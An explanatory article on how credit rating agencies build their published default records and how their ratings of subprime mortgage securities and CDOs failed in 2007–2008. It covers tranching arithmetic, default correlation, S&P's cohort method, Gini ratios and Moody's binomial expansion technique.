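# Credit rating agencies' default records and the failure of structured-finance ratings in 2007–2008

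## What does a credit rating claim, and which securities failed?

A credit rating is a letter grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a debt in full. Private companies called credit rating agencies issue the grades, and Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the business. Investors who cannot study every borrower themselves rely on the grades, and so do regulators. For decades the agencies published default statistics, which showed that companies with high grades rarely failed to pay. The agencies used the same letters for a newer class of securities, built from pools of loans. Between 2002 and 2007, Wall Street sold large amounts of these securities backed by risky American mortgages. In 2007 and 2008 the agencies sharply downgraded many of them, including some that had held the highest grade.

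The episode raises the question of how far a good forecasting record on one kind of case justifies trust on another. The same question faces anyone deciding how much to rely on an AI system with a scored record of past forecasts. But a record can only support trust in what the forecasts claimed, and the meaning of a credit rating is less settled than its letter grade suggests.

### The letter scale

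S&P and Fitch grade from AAA down to D, and Moody's uses much the same scale, from Aaa down to C. The brokerage Charles Schwab compares the S&P and Moody's scales roughly as follows.

| S&P | Moody's | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | Aaa | highest quality, minimal credit risk |
| AA | Aa | very low credit risk |
| A | A | low credit risk |
| BBB | Baa | moderate credit risk; the lowest investment grade |
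| BB, B | Ba, B | speculative, higher credit risk |
| CCC, CC, C | Caa, Ca | very high credit risk |
| D | C | default |

The agencies divide most of these ratings into smaller steps called notches. S&P adds a plus or minus, and Moody's adds a 1, 2 or 3. The most important division is between "investment grade" debt, rated BBB- (Baa3 at Moody's) or higher, and "speculative grade" debt, or junk, which is rated lower.

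Investment-grade ratings draw very fine distinctions between companies' risks of default. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) tabulates the default rates that Fitch assumed for corporate bonds. The yearly rate runs from 0.02% to 0.75% across the ten investment grades, AAA to BBB-, and from 1.07% to almost 30% across the ten speculative grades. Neighbouring investment grades therefore differ, on average, by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year.

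The agencies do not all grade quite the same thing. S&P Global Ratings (2009) mainly grades the likelihood of default, treats what investors recover afterwards as secondary, and states that its ratings are not meant to indicate expected loss. Moody's does grade expected loss, which is the probability of default multiplied by the severity, the share of the money that investors lose if default happens. Moody's defined its long-term ratings this way in a guide issued before the crisis, and still does in *Rating Symbols and Definitions* (2023).

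A secured bond with a 4% chance of default, on which holders would lose a quarter of their money, has the same 1% expected loss as an unsecured bond with a 1% chance of default, on which they would lose all of it. An agency that grades expected loss would rate the two bonds equally, while one that grades the probability of default would rate the unsecured bond well above the secured one. For securities backed by pools of assets, Moody's may limit how far expected recoveries can raise the rating, typically to three to five notches above what default probability alone would earn.

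### Does a letter imply a failure rate?

All three agencies describe their grades primarily as a ranking of debts, and none accepts that a letter stands for a fixed probability of default. Fitch Ratings publishes default histories, but states in *Rating Definitions* (2025) that its grades do not convey a "specific statistical probability of default". Moody's calls its ratings ordinal. S&P Global Ratings warns readers not to treat a grade's historical average default rate as the probability that a debt with that grade will fail.

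Rating agencies have a decent reason not to tie each rating to a fixed default rate, because default rates rise and fall with the economy. Among the companies that S&P rated B, 16.25% defaulted in 1991 and none did in 2007. If an agency tied B to a fixed percentage, it would have to change large numbers of ratings at every turn of the business cycle and then, as Moody's points out, soon reverse most of the changes.

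Yet much of what the agencies do makes little sense unless ratings correspond to numerical default rates. S&P says that its categories are not purely a ranking and that it gives some secondary weight to absolute likelihoods of default. It intends each symbol to connote roughly the same creditworthiness wherever it appears, and its examples range from a Canadian mining company to a British mortgage-backed security. It links AAA to the capacity to keep paying through conditions like the Great Depression, which is an absolute standard, though not a probability. In its investor fact book, S&P Global presents the default rates of each category as the agency's track record. The agencies' computer models also need numerical inputs. Fitch's model for pooled securities assigns a ten-year default probability to each grade. Moody's uses a table of "idealized" default rates that it created in 1989. It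 set the ten-year rates for four middle grades equal to those it had observed among companies between 1970 and 1989, set the rates for Aaa and Aa2 below the historical ones, and interpolated the rest. Moody's insists that these are fixed benchmarks for modelling and that its ratings do not target them.

The disclaimers quoted above all postdate the collapse, but the agencies held the same position earlier. Coval and colleagues noted in 2008 that the agencies stressed an ordinal reading of their grades.

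The disagreement matters little for corporate bonds, because a sound ranking of companies is useful even if the overall default rate changes. It matters much more when an agency rates a security made out of other debts. To rate the safest slice of a pool of BBB- bonds AAA, the agency needs numbers for how often BBB- bonds default and how rarely an AAA security may default, and a ranking alone provides neither. An agency that rates these securities is therefore implicitly claiming a default rate, even if it attaches a disclaimer.

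Forecasters distinguish between discrimination and calibration. *Discrimination* is how well a score separates the debts that will fail from those that will not. *Calibration* is how closely the failure rate that a forecast states or implies matches the rate that occurs. Suppose an agency gives 100 bonds a high grade that implies a 1% failure rate, and another 100 bonds a low grade that implies 10%. If one high-grade bond and ten low-grade bonds fail, the agency has done well on both measures. If five and fifty fail, the grades still identify the safer bonds, because low-grade bonds fail ten times as often as high-grade ones. But the grades are poorly calibrated, and an investor who set money aside for one failure among the high-grade bonds now faces five. If the agency instead gives all 200 bonds a single grade that implies 5.5%, and eleven fail, the grade is perfectly calibrated but doesn't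 help investors choose between bonds.

S&P Global Ratings measures its own performance mainly by rank order, meaning whether higher grades defaulted less often than lower ones over the test period, usually a year. As a secondary check, it compares the level of defaults with that of similar past periods. In the example, an agency that tested only rank order would pass in the year when five times too many bonds failed.

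### Pooling and tranching

The newer securities, known as structured finance, are ranked claims on the payments from a pool of loans or bonds. Each claim is called a *tranche*. Senior tranches lose money only after the pool's losses have wiped out the junior ones. A tranche's *subordination* is the share of the pool that must be lost before that tranche loses anything.

Coval and colleagues explain the effect with two bonds. Each has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. A bank pools the bonds and sells two $1 claims on the pool. The junior claim takes the first dollar of losses, so it defaults if either bond does. The senior claim defaults only if both bonds do. If the bonds default independently, the senior claim has a 1% chance of default (10% of 10%), and the bank has made a fairly safe security from two risky ones. If the bonds always default together,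 the senior claim has a 10% chance of default, the same as either bond alone.

Between these extremes everything turns on *default correlation*, the tendency of debts in a pool to fail together. Write *p* for the chance that one bond fails, *q* for the chance that both fail, and *ρ* for the correlation. The definition that Coval and colleagues use is *ρ* = (*q* − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*)), which rearranges to *q* = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 10% it gives these results:

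| Default correlation | Senior claim fails | Junior claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Each row adds up to 20%, the same as the two bonds held separately, because tranching moves risk between investors without removing any. A modest correlation of 0.2 nearly triples the senior tranche's chance of failure, even though neither bond has become riskier. An agency could therefore judge every bond in the pool correctly and still get the senior tranche badly wrong if it misjudged the correlation between them.

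A larger pool turns a greater share of the money into claims that look safe. With three such bonds and three claims, again assuming independence, the senior claim fails 0.1% of the time, the middle one 2.8% and the junior one 27.1%, so two thirds of the money is in claims safer than the bonds. A bank can also take the junior claims from two separate two-bond pools, combine them and tranche them again. Each junior claim has a 19% chance of failure, and the new senior claim fails only when both do, so its chance of failure is 19% of 19%, or 3.6%. That figure assumes all four bonds fail independently; if they only ever fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as for a single bond.

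### From home loans to ABS CDOs

Banks built the securities that failed by applying this procedure in layers. The bottom layer was subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with poor credit histories. Banks pooled large numbers of them and sold tranches of the pool, called residential mortgage-backed securities (RMBS). RMBS are one type of asset-backed security (ABS), a category that also includes claims on pools of car loans and credit card debt.

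A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is built the same way from a pool of bonds, loans or other tranches. A CDO backed by loans to companies is called a collateralized loan obligation (CLO), and one backed by asset-backed securities is called an ABS CDO. In the years before the crisis, a typical ABS CDO held mostly RMBS tranches. The buyer of an ABS CDO tranche therefore owned a ranked claim on ranked claims on home loans, as in the four-bond case above but on a much larger scale. *Ratings in structured finance* (2008), a report by a study group of central bankers for the Committee on the Global Financial System, concluded that this repackaging had obscured the risks of the underlying mortgages and amplified the impact of their losses.

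The committee also explained why the same letter rating meant something different for residential mortgage-backed securities (RMBS). When an agency rates a company, it judges whether that company will fail in neutral economic conditions. A large mortgage pool averages out the misfortunes of individual households, so its losses depend mostly on the economy as a whole, above all on house prices. A rating on an RMBS tranche is therefore essentially a forecast of how likely the economy is to get bad enough for losses to exceed the tranche's protection.

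Issuers of structured products wanted the letter grades used for ordinary bonds because many investors' rules were based on ratings. The shared letters created what Coval and colleagues called an "illusion of comparability" between the two. About 60% of structured products worldwide were rated AAA, against fewer than 1% of corporate issues, and by mid-2007 the United States alone had 37,000 structured issues with the top rating. Moody's now adds "(sf)" to every structured finance rating to warn that the security's risk may differ from that of a company with the same letter, though it still aims for ratings of both kinds to perform broadly alike over long periods.

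The failure was concentrated in subprime RMBS and the ABS CDOs built on them. In 2007, structured products had far more downgrades than corporate debt, and the downgrades were much steeper.

### The agencies and who pays them

Moody's, S&P and Fitch "by some accounts" issue about 98% of all credit ratings and collect 90% of the revenue, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), a staff report from the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, led by Carl Levin and Tom Coburn.

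John Moody began selling his ratings to investors in 1909, and investors paid for ratings for about sixty years. Moody's began charging bond issuers instead in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974 (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011, *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*). The agencies' customers were now the issuers whose securities they rated. By 2006, structured finance brought in 44% of Moody's Corporation's revenue, compared with 32% from its traditional business of rating corporate bonds.

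In the mid-1970s the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, created the status of "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" for agencies whose ratings counted under its rules, and gave it to the three incumbents. According to a history by the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, the SEC admitted only four more firms over the next 25 years, and mergers had brought the number back to the original three by the end of 2000. White (2010), in *Markets*, argues that regulation had by then made these agencies so central to the bond market that their mistakes were almost certain to do serious damage.

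### From the first mass downgrades to autumn 2008

American house prices peaked in the second quarter of 2006, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Subprime Timeline*, and New Century, the country's largest subprime lender, filed for bankruptcy on 2 April 2007. The mass downgrades came after that. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the Senate staff called them, "perhaps more than any other single event", the immediate trigger of the financial crisis. "Trigger" is a fair word if it doesn't mean "cause". The loans were already going bad, but the downgrades made this public all at once and set off sales of securities that had lost investment grade.

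- 1 June 2007: S&P and Moody's downgraded more than 100 bonds backed by second-lien subprime mortgages, loans that rank behind another mortgage on the same house. The date comes from Preceden's *The Financial Crisis of 2008*, a user-made timeline.
- 7 June 2007: The investment bank Bear Stearns stopped investors from withdrawing money from one of its credit funds. On 31 July it liquidated two hedge funds that held mortgage securities, as the Minneapolis Fed's *Post-Crisis Use of Financial Market Data in Bank Supervision* (2012) records.
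- 10 July 2007: S&P put 612 classes of subprime bonds on watch for possible downgrade, a figure given in The Financial Express' *US mortgage problem fears spark sell-off*. S&P and Moody's between them announced downgrades of more than $17 billion of bonds, The Washington Times (2007) reported, and the Dow Jones index fell 148 points. The agencies had started the year expecting flat house prices nationwide. By July they expected a fall of about 10%.
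- August and September 2007: Hedge funds and other institutions began to report losses on mortgage securities. In Britain, worried savers besieged the bank Northern Rock, DW notes in its chronicle of the crisis.
- 30 January 2008: S&P downgraded or placed on watch more than 8,000 RMBS and CDO securities, by the count in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. The agencies now expected house prices to fall by 20%.
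- 24 March 2008: The Federal Reserve Bank of New York set up a company to help JPMorgan Chase acquire Bear Stearns.
- 11 July 2008: The mortgage lender IndyMac failed, and federal regulators seized it.
- 7 September 2008: The US government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant companies that buy and guarantee American mortgages.
- 15 September 2008: The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy.

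## How is the published default record built, and what does it show?

Before 2007, investors could check the agencies' work using their default studies. Moody's corporate data go back to 1920, and a Moody's study listed by Bordelon (2024) covers default and recovery rates from 1920 to 2010. S&P's series begins in 1981, and the agency updates it every year. *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (Serino and Kraemer, 2025) carries the S&P series to the end of 2024, covers 23,831 companies, and explains the method in enough detail for a reader to repeat the calculations.

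### What counts as a default

S&P counts a company as in default if it misses a payment and does not pay within a short grace period, files for bankruptcy, or makes a distressed exchange. In a distressed exchange, a struggling company gets its creditors to accept materially less than it originally promised them. Of the 145 corporate defaults in 2024, 59.3% were distressed exchanges, 22.1% were bankruptcies, and 18.6% were missed payments.

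A company that restructures its debts and resumes payment re-enters the data as a new company, so the same firm can default more than once. The cinema chain AMC Entertainment appears three times in the 2024 list.

S&P counts every company equally in its default rate, however much the company owes. Enron was the largest rated defaulter of 2001, with $10.8 billion of debt, and WorldCom was the largest of 2002, with $30 billion. Each raised the default rate only as much as a company owing a few hundred million dollars would have. S&P's reason is that counting companies measures the performance of ratings better than counting dollars. That seems right for judging the rating agency, though a dollar-weighted rate might be more useful to investors.

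### From a pool of companies to a cumulative rate

On 1 January each year, S&P groups every company that has an active rating by grade. It calls these cohorts static pools because their membership never changes. It then records which companies in each pool default and when, and reports the results for up to 15 years. A company stays under its starting grade throughout, even if S&P later upgrades or downgrades it. The following January, S&P forms new pools from the companies that still have ratings, using their current grades, and adds any newly rated companies.

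Serino and Kraemer give the example of a company that S&P first rates BB in mid-1986 and downgrades to B in 1988. S&P withdraws the rating in 1990, and the company defaults in 1993. It belongs to the 1987 and 1988 pools as a BB company, and to the 1989 and 1990 pools as a B company. Its default counts in all four pools, for example as a BB default in year seven of the 1987 pool and as a B default in year four of the 1990 pool.

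This design stops an agency from erasing an old mistake with a late downgrade, because the default still counts against the original BB rating. The protection is much weaker for one-year default rates. If an agency cuts a company to CCC in December and the company fails in February, the one-year figures record the default under CCC, where defaults are expected.

To get a cumulative default rate, S&P first works out a separate rate for each year after the start. It divides the number of companies in a pool that default in that year by the number that had not defaulted before it. It then averages the results across all the pools, giving larger pools more weight. If *d*1 is the average rate for the first year, *d*2 for the second and so on, the cumulative default rate over *T* years is:

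*D*(*T*) = 1 − (1 − *d*1)(1 − *d*2)...(1 − *dT*)

Each bracket is the share of surviving companies that get through one more year. Multiplying the brackets gives the share that get through all *T* years, and the rest have defaulted. These are S&P's figures for all rated companies together:

| Year after start | Survivors that default in the year | Share surviving to year's end | Cumulative default rate |
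|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50% | 98.50% | 1.50% |
| 2 | 1.43% | 97.09% | 2.91% |
| 3 | 1.26% | 95.87% | 4.13% |
| 4 | 1.06% | 94.85% | 5.15% |
| 5 | 0.90% | 94.00% | 6.00% |

Adding the five yearly rates would give 6.15%, which is slightly too high because the later rates apply only to the companies that are left.

The averages for longer horizons draw on fewer pools. S&P has 44 pools with at least one year of results, but only 35 with at least ten. A ten-year rate therefore combines results from pools of different ages, and it may not match what any actual group of companies experienced. S&P cautions that the averages become less reliable at longer horizons.

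### Companies that stop being rated

By the end of 2024, S&P had removed 3,556 of the 23,831 companies in its data because they defaulted and another 13,432, more than half of the total, because they no longer had a rating. Most reasons for withdrawing a rating are harmless, such as a merger or the repayment of all the company's debt. But some companies lose their ratings because they are in financial trouble and refuse to give S&P the information it needs.

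S&P keeps watching these companies to try to catch any later default. When it finds one, it counts the default in every pool the company belonged to while it had a rating. These defaults make up about 14.8% of all defaults in the data. However, S&P leaves a default out of the one-year rate for the year it occurred if it withdrew the company's rating before 1 January of that year.

In its multi-year default rates, S&P counts a company that has lost its rating as a survivor unless it learns that the company has defaulted. Suppose a pool starts with 1,000 companies, 500 lose their ratings over ten years, and 50 of the other 500 default. The published ten-year default rate would be 5%, which is correct if none of the companies that lost their ratings defaulted. If they defaulted as often as the rest and nobody noticed, the true rate would be 10%. S&P does find many of these later defaults, so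 its real error must be much smaller than in this example. But readers have to trust that its search is thorough. This matters most for the weakest companies, because S&P withdraws the ratings of 11.3% of speculative-grade companies in an average year, compared with 4.7% of investment-grade ones.

S&P also recalculates the whole history in each edition, back to the end of 1980, and each new edition replaces the last. The revisions can be small. S&P first reported a one-year Gini ratio of 90.7% for 2023, and the following edition implies 90.2%. Still, the agency that made the forecasts also compiles the record of how they turned out, and can revise it. A table published today for the years before 2007 is not exactly the one that investors saw at the time.

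### How the Gini ratio is computed

The Gini ratio is S&P's main summary of how well its ratings separate companies that default from those that don't. To compute it, S&P ranks all the companies from the lowest grade to the highest and plots a Lorenz curve. For each grade, the horizontal axis shows the share of all companies rated at that grade or lower, and the vertical axis shows the share of all defaulters rated at that grade or lower. If ratings were no better than chance, the curve would follow the diagonal, because the lowest-rated 10% of companies would contain about 10% of the defaulters. Perfect ratings would produce a curve that reached 100% of the defaulters before it included any company that did not default. The Gini ratio is the area between the actual curve and the diagonal, divided by the area between the perfect curve and the diagonal.

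S&P's own illustration has CCC companies making up 10% of the total and 50% of the defaulters, which puts the first point of the curve at (10, 50). To complete the example, suppose there are 1,000 companies and 20 of them default:

| Grade | Companies | Defaulters | Point on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCC | 100 | 10 | (10, 50) |
| B and BB | 400 | 9 | (50, 95) |
| Investment grade | 500 | 1 | (100, 100) |

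The area under this curve is 0.8025 when both axes run from 0 to 1. Subtracting the 0.5 under the diagonal leaves an area of 0.3025 between the curve and the diagonal. For a perfect curve, which would reach the top after 2% of the companies, that area would be 0.49. The Gini ratio is 0.3025 / 0.49, or about 62%.

The Gini ratio can be read more simply as the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter had a lower grade than a randomly chosen survivor, minus the chance that it had a higher one. In the example, these chances are 68.3% and 6.6%, and in the remaining pairs the two companies share a grade.

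For 2024, S&P Global reports a global one-year Gini ratio of 89.4%, against a long-run weighted average of 82.9%. By this measure, ratings separate companies that are about to default from the rest very well. But a one-year test is fairly easy for an agency that can revise its ratings at any time, and much of the score reflects S&P noticing trouble that was already under way. Of the 130 companies rated at the start of 2024 that defaulted during the year, 97 were already in the CCC/C category, which S&P reserves for companies currently vulnerable to nonpayment. Since 1981, the median defaulter had a B+ rating seven years before default, B- nine months before, and CCC about a month before.

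Someone who buys a bond and keeps it needs the rating to stay reliable for longer. The average ratio falls to 75.1% over three years, 71.7% over five and 69.2% over seven. It falls further for financial companies, to 59.7% over seven years. The median financial company that defaulted was rated BBB-, which is investment grade, seven years before it defaulted. That result is based on only 339 defaults, compared with 3,217 among other companies, so I would not rely on it too heavily.

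The ratio also tends to fall when defaults rise, because a recession can quickly push highly rated companies into default. Ratings therefore tend to be worse at separating risky companies from safe ones in high-default years, when investors most need them to do so.

### Default rates by grade

The Gini ratio uses only the order of the grades, so it gives no information about calibration. For that, a reader has to look at the default rates themselves. Serino and Kraemer give these averages for 1981 to 2024:

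| Grade | One year | Five years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.00% | 0.34% | 0.67% |
| AA | 0.02% | 0.28% | 0.65% |
| A | 0.05% | 0.39% | 1.03% |
| BBB | 0.14% | 1.36% | 2.86% |
| BB | 0.56% | 5.75% | 10.44% |
| B | 2.93% | 15.60% | 22.02% |
| CCC/C | 26.12% | 46.53% | 50.43% |

No company that began a year with a AAA rating defaulted during that year. Over ten years, about one AAA company in 150 defaulted, compared with more than one in five companies rated B.

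Corporate defaults fell by 19% in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Defaults Down, Credit Quality Up*, but five-year default rates changed little in S&P's 2025 study. Sheridan (2026), writing for the Australian bond broker FIIG, cites rates from that study of 0.41% for A- and 2.31% for BBB-. A year earlier the figures were 0.42% and 2.40%. No company rated investment grade defaulted in 2025, although one defaulter had been investment grade the year before.

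Default rates in the table generally rise as ratings fall, and the pattern is strong, but the order breaks down near the top. AAA companies defaulted slightly more often than AA companies over both five and ten years. The ten-year rate is 0.37% for AA+, 0.83% for AA and 0.59% for AA-, and it is slightly lower for A- than for A. From BBB+ downwards, the ten-year rate rises with every step down the scale. So few highly rated companies default that a handful of cases can reverse the order of neighbouring grades. The record therefore supports the claim that AAA and AA companies are both very safe, but not that one is safer than the other.

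Default rates for the same rating have also differed by region. Over ten years, 3.80% of BBB companies defaulted in the United States, 2.11% in emerging markets and 1.43% in Europe. The regional data do not all cover the same years equally well, which may explain some of the gap.

Differences over time are larger still. The swing in B defaults between 1991 and 2007 was extreme, but investment-grade pools varied too. Within ten years, 4.24% of the companies in the 1982 pool had defaulted, compared with 1.57% of those in the 1989 pool. An investor who applied the long-run average of 1.69% to the 1982 pool would have expected fewer than half the defaults that occurred. Moody's forecasts the overall default rate separately. In early 2021, a report listed on its *Default Trends and Rating Transitions* page used a statistical model to predict that the global speculative-grade default rate would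 fall from 6.7% to 4.2% by the end of the year.

### What the record could prove before the crisis

The averages above include the corporate defaults of 2008 and 2009, which nobody could have seen in 2006. Those years can be excluded using S&P's yearly counts. From 1981 to 2006, 59 companies defaulted in a year they had begun with an investment-grade rating. S&P's investment-grade ratings in that period covered about 53,600 company-years (one company rated for one year is one company-year). The default rate was therefore about 0.11% a year, or one in 900. None of the 59 had started the year at AAA.

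This is good evidence that S&P could pick out companies unlikely to fail within a year. It held up through two large waves of defaults, which peaked in 1991 and 2001. Companies with high grades usually weakened slowly before they failed, which gave investors some warning. The average downgrade since 1981 has been only 1.7 notches.

The 59 defaults are weaker evidence than 59 independent events would be, because defaults cluster. Twenty-seven of them came from 2000 to 2002, including 13 in 2002. If one bad recession can produce almost half of the defaults in a 26-year record, the number of recessions matters more than the number of companies, and the record contained very few recessions.

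Another problem with the multi-year rates is that each default counts in several pools. Lumen Technologies, a telecommunications company first rated by S&P in 1980, defaulted in 2024. Its default counts in all ten of the most recent pools, as a first-year default in the 2024 pool, a second-year default in the 2023 pool and so on. By the end of 2006, S&P had 17 pools with a full ten years of results, but they overlapped so much that they covered fewer than three separate decades.

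The long-run safety of AAA companies also depends partly on what happens after they lose that rating. Fifteen years after holding a AAA rating, only 12.6% of companies still had it. Another 34.4% had slipped to AA, 35.0% had no rating, and 0.9% had defaulted. Unlike a tranche of a mortgage pool, a company has managers who can cut costs, sell assets or raise new money, so it could lose its AAA rating gradually and still pay its debts for decades.

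Emerging-market companies had also provided an earlier warning about clean default records in unfamiliar markets. In S&P's data, none of these companies with a speculative-grade rating defaulted from 1993 to 1997, but 8.9% did in 1998, the year after the Asian financial crisis began. The samples were small, and the five years without defaults mainly showed that the companies had not yet been through a crisis.

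### What the corporate record left out

S&P's corporate study excludes structured finance and government debt, which the agency reports on separately. Its tables therefore could not show whether a AAA tranche of subprime mortgages was as safe as a AAA company, however well the corporate ratings performed.

S&P's separate series on structured finance goes back to 1976. S&P Global's investor fact book gives a five-year default rate of 3.49% for AAA structured securities, about ten times the 0.34% for companies with the same rating. The structured-finance average runs to 2024 and includes the collapse, so it doesn't show the record that buyers had in 2006.

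Even a long default record for structured finance as a whole would have revealed little about its newest securities. A five-year default rate needs five years of results, so a subprime security first rated in 2004 could not have had one until 2009. These securities also had not been through a national fall in house prices. The agencies set the standard for them using default rates derived largely from their long record for companies.

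## How did the agencies rate mortgage securities and CDOs?

An AAA rating on an ABS CDO tranche depended on two separate calculations. First, an agency's mortgage analysts rated the tranches backed by a pool of home loans. Then a different group at the same agency treated those mortgage tranches much like corporate bonds and rated the tranches of a CDO built from them. The agency used the corporate default record mainly in the second calculation, to get a starting estimate of how often the CDO's assets would default and to set the default rate that each new tranche had to meet.

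Much of what outsiders know about this process comes from *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie 2011). Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, reconstructed the process from 87 interviews and the agencies' technical documents. Most of the interviews took place after the crisis began, when people had reasons to remember selectively, but the documents provide a check on many of the details.

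### From home loans to an RMBS rating

S&P began rating securitizations in 1978 and Moody's in 1983. At first their analysts compared each mortgage pool as a whole with a benchmark pool, and demanded more protection for the tranches if the new pool looked riskier. From the mid-1990s the agencies added models that analyzed each loan individually. S&P's model was called LEVELS, Moody's was Mortgage Metrics (M3), and Fitch's was ResiLogic. Their inputs included the loan's size relative to the house's value and the borrower's FICO score, a measure of creditworthiness that Fair Isaac first developed for other consumer credit. The agencies estimated how much each factor mattered from the payment histories of earlier mortgages.

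According to S&P Global, its LEVELS model makes two estimates for every loan. *Foreclosure frequency* is the probability that the borrower defaults, and *loss severity* is the share of the loan that the lender loses if that happens. Asset Securitization Report's *Refinements in S&P's RMBS Criteria* describes one revision, version 5.6, which S&P applied to every deal that closed from 1 December 2003. Version 5.6 added an index of house-price volatility for each metropolitan area and a new way of scoring severity. A report by Fitch (1998) describes a model with the same two components and a separate multiple of foreclosure frequency for each rating.

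An AAA tranche has to survive conditions far worse than average, so S&P sized tranches using a stress scenario for each grade rather than the average loss alone. For AAA, the scenario was a return to the mortgage default rates of the Great Depression, and S&P used LEVELS to adapt it to each pool. In MacKenzie's example, if 10% of the loans in a benchmark pool of good-quality mortgages would default in the AAA stress, 40% might default in a pool of poorly documented subprime loans with small deposits. S&P also assumed higher severity in harsher scenarios, because foreclosed houses would sell for less.

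If 40% of the loans defaulted and the lender lost half of each, the pool would lose 20% of its value, so S&P would want other tranches or reserves to absorb at least 20% before the AAA tranche lost anything. A BBB tranche had to survive only a milder stress, so it needed less protection. S&P still uses roughly this method. S&P Global's *Understanding the Proposed Changes to Our U.S. RMBS Criteria* (2024) starts from the defaults of an idealized pool under AAA and B stresses, then adjusts them loan by loan.

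The agencies also used the stress scenario instead of explicitly estimating default correlation. Once analysts had chosen how weak an economy to assume, they treated borrowers' defaults as independent. This is a sensible simplification if a weak economy is the main reason borrowers default together. To account for local slumps, the agencies required more protection for pools concentrated in one region. Lenders therefore spread their pools across the country, which became important later in the securitization chain.

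Moody's set its Aaa standard differently in M3 Subprime, a new model it began developing in 2005. Roger Stein, who led the work, described the model to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis. According to the commission's *Key Excerpts from FCIC Staff Interview of Roger Stein*, the model simulated 1,250 economic scenarios and calculated the mortgage pool's loss in each. It then multiplied the worst loss by more than two to get a starting point for the protection that an Aaa tranche needed.

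Moody's set the factor by judgment, adjusting it until the losses on a set of representative pools matched what its mortgage analysts thought appropriate. Stein said that the historical data gave no guidance on extreme losses, and that the analysts thought even the average losses it implied were too low. His team therefore changed many of the model's estimates to make the loans look riskier. For example, it lowered the estimated rate at which borrowers refinanced or otherwise repaid early. A repaid loan can no longer default, so slower repayment leaves more loans in the pool that could default.

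Stein reasonably defended using a model, arguing that past data were informative about how repayment, default and severity interacted, and that the model let Moody's rank different pools consistently. But the level of loss that an Aaa tranche had to withstand was still an expert opinion, which neither the corporate default record nor the mortgage record had tested.

The analysts adjusted the model's output and then examined how cash would flow through the deal. Sources of protection included junior tranches, *excess spread* (the interest that borrowers pay beyond what the investors and the deal's costs require), and *overcollateralization* (a pool of loans that adds up to more than the securities sold against it). A rating committee decided the final grade and could depart from the model.

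The table shows typical results from *The Lemon-Squeezing Problem* (Hardie and MacKenzie, 2014) for the tranches of a subprime mortgage pool and of a "mezzanine" ABS CDO, which is built from the BBB tranches of many such pools.

| Grade | Share of subprime RMBS | Share of mezzanine ABS CDO |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 81% | 76% |
| AA | 11% | 8% |
| A | 4% | 6% |
| BBB | 3% | 6% |
| Lower or unrated | 1% | 4% |

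A bank got about $30 million of BBB securities from $1 billion of subprime mortgages. After these securities were repackaged into a CDO, about $23 million of the $30 million was rated AAA. The most protected part, the super-senior tranche, made up 62% of the whole CDO.

### From RMBS tranches to a CDO rating

The agencies' CDO groups had gained their experience rating pools of corporate bonds and loans. When they rated a corporate CDO, they reused the letter grade that the corporate department had already given each company instead of analysing the company again. All three agencies handled ABS CDOs the same way, using the mortgage analysts' grades instead of corporate ones. This fitted the existing division of labour and let the CDO groups use their models almost unchanged.

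A CDO model needs each asset's default probability, the share of the money that investors recover after a default, and the correlations between the assets. For companies, the agencies could take default probabilities from the default record. In the early 1990s, for instance, Moody's estimated the ten-year default rate at 1.0% for Aaa companies and 4.4% for Baa companies. For an RMBS tranche, the CDO group inferred the default probability from the tranche's letter grade. The agencies later began to adjust for evidence that asset-backed securities defaulted less often than corporate bonds with the same letter grade, which made the CDOs look even safer.

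With these inputs, the model simulated the pool many times and produced a range of possible losses with a probability for each. To turn these results into letter grades, the agency used the corporate record again, comparing a CDO tranche's chance of loss with the default rate attached to each grade. (Moody's, which grades expected loss, compared expected losses instead.) The default table in Fitch's CDO model, which Coval and colleagues reproduce, came from a study of historical data on corporate bonds. It gives a ten-year default probability of 0.19% for AAA, 3.74% for BBB and 7.26% for BBB-.

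A bank designing a CDO could work backwards from the AAA default rate to find the smallest subordination that would reduce the senior tranche's chance of loss to that rate. It could then sell everything above that level as AAA.

The agency used the default history of companies to set a target failure rate for the new securities, and the bank sized each tranche so that its failure rate in the model met that target. If the model's inputs were wrong, an AAA tranche could have a very different chance of failure from an AAA company.

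### Moody's binomial expansion

The hardest input to choose was the correlation between defaults. The agencies knew from the corporate data that they could not treat defaults as independent. Of the companies that Moody's rated Ba at the start of 1974, 6.1% defaulted within ten years, compared with 21.2% of the 1981 group. If companies defaulted independently, the rates for large groups with the same rating would be much closer.

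In their early CDO work, S&P and Moody's borrowed the approach used for mortgages. They raised the default probabilities, with larger increases for higher target grades, and then calculated as if defaults were independent. They also penalized poorly diversified pools. When companies from a single industry made up more than 8% of a pool, S&P lowered the grades of all that industry's debts before doing the calculation.

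Moody's went on to develop the *binomial expansion technique*, which replaces the real pool with a simpler, imaginary one. An analyst first gives the pool a *diversity score*, *D*, which is the number of independent bonds that would be about as well diversified as the actual pool. A pool of 100 bonds from a few related industries might have a score of only 20. The model then treats the pool as *D* equal-sized bonds, each with the same default probability *p*. The chance that exactly *j* of them default is given by the ordinary binomial formula:

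P(*j* defaults) = [*D*! / (*j*!(*D* − *j*)!)] · *p*^*j* · (1 − *p*)^(*D* − *j*)

For example, suppose each bond in a pool has a 5% chance of default over five years and investors recover half their money after a default. If a senior tranche starts to lose money once the pool has lost more than 12% of its value, more than 24% of the bonds would have to default before that happened.

| Diversity score | Defaults needed | Chance that the senior tranche loses money |
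|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 0.002% |
| 20 | 5 | 0.26% |
| 10 | 3 | 1.2% |

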